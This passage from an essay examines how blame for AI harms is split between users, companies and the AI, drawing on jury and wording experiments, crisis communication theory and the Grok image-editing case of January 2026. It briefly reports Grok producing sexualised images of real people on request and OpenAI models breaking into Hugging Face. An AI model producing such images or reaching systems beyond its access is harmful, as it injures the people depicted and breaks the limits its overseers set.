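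In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, jurors moved some of its share of the blame to the user or the victim instead of the company. That figure includes jurors who kept everyone else's shares in proportion. Counting only increases beyond those proportional ones lowers it to 27%. Some jurors might have changed their numbers on a second attempt even without the new instruction, and the study had no comparison group to test this. Still, both measures suggest that blaming "the AI" can leave the people it harmed worse off.

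As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that courts could let the victim collect the whole award from a company that deployed AI without reasonable care, even if the user shares the fault. The victim would still lose the part that matches their own share of the fault. This would help most when the user has no money, but a company with a small share of the fault might have to pay a careless user's share too.

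### Whether wording moves the blame

If people assign blame according to the story they hear, a company might benefit from choosing its words carefully. Petersen and Almor gave their students two versions of the story, one in which the chatbot "made an error" and one in which the company had created a tool that produced a dangerous recommendation. After adjusting for each student's experience with AI, they found that students held the company less responsible when the chatbot was the actor. But the company's unadjusted average responsibility rating was slightly higher in that version, at 72 compared with 69, so this is weak evidence.

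A larger experiment found that describing AI in human-like language barely changed whom people held responsible for harms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 718 Americans read articles about AI that either used or avoided such language. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on society but hardly changed how responsible they thought users and developers were.

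None of the experiments described here compared the words "misuse" and "system failure" while keeping the facts the same. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, information about who chose the crime shifted blame by dozens of points. A label probably has the most influence when it supplies that kind of information, for instance by leading people to assume that somebody meant to cause harm.

### What a company gains by looking like a victim

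Situational crisis communication theory, associated with the communication researcher Timothy Coombs, predicts how much a crisis will hurt an organisation's reputation. People look for the cause of a bad surprise, and they get angry with an organisation they think could have controlled it. The theory divides crises into three groups, which the last column of the table applies to AI.

| How people see the crisis | Responsibility they assign | Examples in the theory | A possible AI case |
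|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation is a victim | Very little | Natural disasters, product tampering | A thief steals a model and retrains it for fraud |
| It was an accident | Some | Technical faults | An unexpected bug makes a chatbot give wrong doses |
| The organisation could have prevented it | A great deal | Human error, misconduct | Managers release a model after testers report a weak safeguard |

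The theory also predicts more damage when a company has had a similar crisis before or has treated people badly. A crisis in which it is a victim should then do as much damage as an accident normally would, and an accident as much as a preventable crisis. Experiments have repeatedly found that organisations lose more of their reputation when people hold them more responsible.

A company that calls a jailbreak an attack is asking people to see the company as a victim. That is easier to accept when someone has stolen a model than when someone has typed a request into a public chatbot, since everyone uses a chatbot by typing requests. The claim also becomes less convincing each time the same thing happens. Under Coombs's theory, an organisation should tell people how to protect themselves and what it is doing to prevent another crisis before it attends to its reputation.

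### When the denial fails

Denying responsibility can look effective in an experiment that ends right after the denial, but in real life a court or regulator may later find the company responsible. Coombs and colleagues studied denials followed by such a finding, and argued that experiments without one are misleading about how well denial works. In *Crisis communication*, an Emerald Publishing interview about why denying responsibility doesn't work, Coombs recommends "stealing thunder", or revealing bad news before somebody else does. This helps less if the company already has a bad reputation. OpenAI did something similar when it announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

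An experiment by Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, reached a different result. When an invented company was accused of corruption, denial restored more trust than an apology, even when the evidence against the company was strong. Strong evidence may still leave doubt that an official finding would remove. Apologising for corruption also means admitting dishonesty, while apologising for a weak safeguard may only mean admitting poor work. AI companies should therefore be cautious about applying the result to their own failures.

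Both experiments tested denial in general, and neither had a company blame its users. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) cites slightly closer evidence from earlier research, in which people kept more trust in robots that accepted responsibility for an error than in robots that blamed something else. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a user of AI companion apps described a lead developer who answered complaints by suggesting that users must have prompted the harmful behaviour or wanted it. The user found this more worrying than the original problem. This is one person's account, but it shows how a company can lose trust by blaming customers who were asking for help.

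### Who was responsible for Grok's images

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. X belonged to xAI, Grok's maker. Both the company's warnings and its early restrictions were aimed at users:

| January 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Elon Musk, followed by X | Warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it |
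| 9 | X | Limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked access to Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Began investigating whether X had assessed and reduced the risks to users |
| 14 | California's attorney general | Began investigating xAI |
| 14 | X | Announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users |
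| 26 | The European Commission | Began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok |

X limited the tools to subscribers, arguing that this would help hold abusers accountable, which made sense if the problem was misuse. But subscribers could still make the images, and the British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims. The block on 14 January was a repair to the product, since it applied regardless of who the user was or why they wanted the images. The repair was incomplete, because journalists still got sexualised images from Grok afterwards.

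Musk's explanation on 14 January treated the harm as both misuse and system failure. He said that Grok made images only when users asked for them, but also that hacked prompts might produce unexpected results, which the company would fix as bugs. Grok had complied with many requests that involved no hacking.

The users who made these images were maliciously misusing Grok, so the company's warning was fair but incomplete. Under Coombs's theory, however, X would struggle to present itself as a victim after showing that it could restrict the tool within two weeks. The order of events suggests that pressure over the product helped bring about the wider block. But the regulators' questions, the national bans and the public anger all arrived within days, so the timing doesn't show how much the regulators' questions contributed on their own.

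### What surveys can and can't show

Americans have become more worried about AI but also more willing to trust businesses to use it responsibly. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that half of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The same year, a survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that 31% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. Neither survey isolates the effect of calling a harm misuse or system failure. People's opinions could also have changed because of job worries, better products or their own experience with chatbots.

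OpenAI's defence in the Raine case made headlines, but no published poll appears to have measured whether it changed people's trust in the company. OpenAI may have left the word "misuse" out of its public statement because it expected the word to sound harsh outside a courtroom, although it has not said so.

Researchers could test whether blaming the user makes a company lose more trust if its safeguards are later found to be too weak. They would give all participants the same facts about a chatbot harm and vary only the company's explanation. They would then tell some participants that a regulator had found the safeguards too weak, and measure trust before and after that finding.

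### Excusing people who meant harm

When people blame the system, those who did harm on purpose may receive too little blame. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found across three studies that people who see human-like qualities in an AI are more likely to blame it for wrongdoing, and warned that others could use it as a scapegoat. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with unrestricted use of ChatGPT also tended to take credit for right answers and blame the AI for wrong ones.

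Carro and Lagnado's results are fairly reassuring about deliberate crimes, since people still put the most blame on the user who ordered the hack, even when the developer was reckless. But such a user could escape much of the blame by claiming that the AI chose to hack, and the chatbot's records may be the only way to disprove this.

People can hold a user and a company fully responsible at the same time, but jurors who divide fault into percentages have to take every point they add to the company's share from someone else. Criminal courts, however, can punish the person who used Grok to humiliate a classmate without deciding how much xAI should have done to prevent it.
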